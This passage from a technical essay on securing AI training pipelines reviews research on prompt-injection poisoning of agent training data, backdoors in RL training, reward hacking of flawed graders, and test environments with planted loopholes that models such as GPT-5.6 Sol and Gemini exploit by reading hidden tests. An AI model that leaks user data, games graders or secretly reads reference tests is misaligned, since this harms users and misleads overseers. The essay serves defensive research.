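An attacker may also control only a web page or tool that an agent uses. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied pipelines in which a strong "teacher" model explores websites and tools, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate its recorded actions. The attacker hides instructions in a page or in a tool's output. The teacher follows them and sends a user's details to the attacker's server, and the recording of these actions becomes training data for the student.

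In a test with customer-service tools, 200 poisoned recordings out of 4,000 (5%) were enough to make the student leak data in every test task when the same hidden instructions appeared. In a test with websites, poisoning 2.3% of recordings made the attack succeed 92% of the time. The hidden instructions alone fooled models without the poisoned training 17% and 41% of the time in the two tests, so most of the effect came from the poisoning. Training also raised task success in the customer-service test from 23% to 44%, so the developer would see a successful training run.

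The students learned by imitation, but Boisvert and colleagues also trained a poisoned one with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, with a reward for completing each task. After three passes, task success had risen from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate had only fallen from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks never contained the trigger, so the reward did not penalise the backdoor behaviour. A backdoor in a downloaded checkpoint can therefore survive training even when the environment and grader are sound.

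Boisvert and colleagues tried to filter the data with four safety models. On the website data, the best model detected 69% of poisoned recordings with no false alarms, but it detected fewer than 10% in the customer-service data. Rejecting every recording that contacts an unapproved address might work better against this attack, because the malicious action always sends data to an address that the task doesn't need. However, this rule would miss data sent through an approved email account.

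Attackers can also poison the tasks themselves. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models without changing the grader, by adding poisoned data amounting to less than 2% of the training set.

Ordinary held-out tests are poor at detecting any of these attacks, because they are unlikely to contain a trigger that only the attacker knows. Held-out tests are more useful when the fault is in the grader.

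### Approved graders that reward wrong answers

Graders for mathematics usually use fixed rules to compare the agent's answer with a known one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that three widely used rule-based graders almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average reject 14% of correct ones. For example, a grader might not match "180 minutes" with "3 hours". The problem worsened with stronger models, whose answers vary more.

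These rejections can mislead training. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct and the grader rejects one because of its format. Under GRPO, the rejected answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, so the model learns to avoid a correct answer.

A language model can recognise more forms of a correct answer than rules can, so Huang and colleagues used one to recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. Adding an unmodified model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the trained agent's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3. They then fine-tuned this model for grading. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

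The better grader gave worse results in training. Huang and colleagues compared its rewards with the verdicts of GPT-4o, a much stronger model, on answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The two agreed closely for about 450 iterations. Then the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run and the agent's benchmark results collapsed. The agent had learned to answer with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the grader accepted. The best checkpoint scored 55.6, barely better than with rules alone.

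Nobody altered the grader, so its digest would have matched throughout. GPT-4o served as a held-out test because its verdicts did not affect the agent's reward. Those verdicts agreed closely with human reviewers' on a sample of 1,000 answers. But GPT-4o can make mistakes too, so comparing its verdicts with the reward only estimates how far the reward had drifted from measuring correctness.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, removed this uncertainty with a task whose true reward a program can compute exactly. A set of access rules allows or blocks a request according to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all and find the smallest sets of features that settle each decision. A language model has to explain decisions by naming the features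 responsible. Apart from small penalties, its true reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named features that matter and R is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the model named.

One faulty grader checked only whether the features a model named were sufficient to settle the decision. Suppose three features settle it and the model names those three plus five others. The faulty grader gives a reward of 1, but precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the correct reward, their harmonic mean, is about 0.55. If the model named only the three, the faulty grader and a correct one would both give 1.

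Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with this grader. On 96 held-out cases, the grader's final reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to name more features. In two runs that used the exact reward instead, the true reward rose to 0.838 and 0.905.

Another faulty grader checked only whether the model stated the correct decision. Nearly every attempt passed, so the attempts in each group had equal rewards and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

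The sufficiency grader also did harm in ten further runs with other software, models and settings. The harm was smaller in these runs, where the true reward was 0.02–0.10 below that of exact training, compared with 0.22 below in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, but none accounted for it. The direction of the effect therefore looks well supported, but its size in another pipeline is hard to predict.

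### Reviewing and testing a grader before signing it

Most of these faults were present before training began, so a team could look for them before it signs. One useful measure, from Arunkumar and colleagues, is the selection error, which is how often a grader prefers the worse of two outputs whose true quality differs. A tie counts as half an error, so a perfect grader scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. The sufficiency grader scored 0.208. The grader that checked only the decision scored 0.504, so it was no better than random guessing at recognising a good explanation.

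Selection error is more informative than the number of wrong verdicts because GRPO depends mainly on how a grader ranks attempts. An outdated grader that lacked one access rule gave different verdicts from the exact reward in about 10% of all cases, but training with it went equally well because it still ranked most explanations correctly. Graders that overrated outputs did more harm than those that underrated them, so a team that has to choose between the two should probably prefer the stricter grader.

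For the leap-year environment, a reviewer could write a dozen repairs of known quality, including a correct one, one that handles only some dates, one that deletes the date check and one that does nothing. Grading the repair that deletes the check would have exposed the flaw in the grader's first release.

Huang and colleagues also tested graders on 13 kinds of deliberately bad answers, including empty symbols, gibberish and confident claims of correctness, and applied each kind to 471 problems. The fine-tuned grader accepted 29.5% of the answers made of empty symbols. Another grader, xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted 0.2%. When they later trained an agent with xVerify-3B, the grader's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

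The test is more useful for identifying a risk than for predicting whether training will fail. The unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 23.6% of the empty-symbol answers but caused no visible trouble in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that the agent was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a stronger agent could fail with the same signed grader.

Other researchers have begun to automate this kind of review. Arunkumar and colleagues cite work by Ray (2026) that feeds graders large numbers of generated inputs to find bugs before training. They also cite an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that 28.5% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified accept an incorrect repair.

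Static scanning, which examines code without running it, could flag other problems, such as grader code that reads the clock, uses the network, opens unlisted files or gives a reward of 1 after an error. It could also flag unexplained text strings, such as the customer's name in the backdoored leap-year grader. Scanning can't assess a learned reward model, which needs testing instead.

In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built several checks into the process that produced 32,112 tasks for agents that operate a computer. One AI agent creates the starting state and the solved state of each task. A second writes the reward code from the task description and the two states, without access to the first agent's scripts. If one agent did both jobs, its reward code would tend to check whether someone had followed that agent's steps rather than whether the task was complete.

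The system then runs the reward code on both states and repeats the process until the code distinguishes them. Language models vote on each task's clarity and risk of reward hacking, among other things, and another model attempts the task to check whether the reward tracks success. The smaller of two models trained on this data improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on a separate computer-use benchmark. This gain suggests the rewards were mostly sound, but it would not reveal a few exploitable graders among 32,000.

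### Environments with planted loopholes

Even careful reviewers miss loopholes, so it helps to know whether the agent is learning to look for them. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds known loopholes to text games, such as a hidden file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. A program records every use of a loophole, so nobody has to judge the agent's behaviour afterwards. Twelve language models used loopholes in an average of 17.2% of test sequences, each consisting of three games. Most models used them more often when the task was harder. In a separate test, three models kept their memory from game to game, and a model that had used a loophole once almost always did so again.

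*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied the method to 89 realistic terminal tasks, which are closer to the leap-year repair. It placed the reference solution and the tests in a folder named `admin` and monitored access to it. With no special instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. With a general warning not to exploit vulnerabilities, the rate fell to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose to 59.8% for Gemini. When the prompt explicitly forbade reading the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol never opened it, but Gemini still did in 16.3% of tasks.

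The monitor detects only planted loopholes, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound. The rates without instructions may still overstate deliberate cheating. The note in the folder describes the files as reference solutions and tests but doesn't forbid reading them. An agent exploring its workspace could open them without meaning to cheat. In one case, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them.

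A low cheating rate on one kind of loophole is also weak evidence of a low rate on others. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and two other models cheated in at most 2% of cases on EvilGenie, but in 78–100% on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass the tests only by violating the specification.

These experiments tested finished models, but a training team could run the same environments at each checkpoint. The team should keep these environments out of the training data, since rewarding the agent for exploiting a loophole would teach it to do so again. It could enforce this separation with the `purpose` field in the signed descriptor. If the agent exploits loopholes more often at one checkpoint than at the last, some grader in the training mix is probably rewarding shortcuts, and the team would know to look for it even though every signature is valid.

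### What a signature still adds, and the trust it can wrongly create

Signing can't prevent a supplier from shipping a malicious simulator, but it makes the affected runs easier to find afterwards. Suppose a team that used twenty environments over a year learns that release 4 of one simulator contains Daze. If each run recorded the digest of the descriptor it used, the team can search for every run that loaded release 4. With only a name such as `simulator:latest` on record, it may have to treat every run as suspect.

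The signature also links the release to its supplier, which gives investigators a place to start but does not prove that the supplier is guilty. A supplier who denies shipping the malicious version would have to explain how someone else used its private key, but attackers do steal keys. An honest supplier might also have signed code that contained a compromised dependency.

The team can then remove the supplier from the list of accepted signers or, if only the old release is bad, raise the minimum accepted release number. Either change affects only later loads, so someone also has to stop the runs that have already started.

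Revocation doesn't repair models that have already learned the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time. Retraining from a checkpoint saved before the first affected run is safer. The team also has to find every model that started from an affected checkpoint or learned from its outputs, so each training record should include the digest of the starting weights.

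The main objection to signing is that people may trust a signed environment more than they should. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, points out that signatures, hashes and similar records "do not independently establish behavioral safety". A busy engineer who sees that verification passed may skip the review that could have found a fault. A malicious supplier can easily exploit this by signing everything properly.

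The objection is a good reason to state in the descriptor what the reviewer did. For a grader, the descriptor could include the digest of the test set, the selection error and the share of deliberately bad answers that the grader accepted. OpenEnv's proposed validation service, RFC 008, might be a good place to produce these results. A worker could then reject a grader that has a valid signature but no test results, or one that accepted more than, say, 1% of the bad answers. The supplier shouldn't be the only party to run these tests, because a supplier willing to hide a backdoor would also sign false results.
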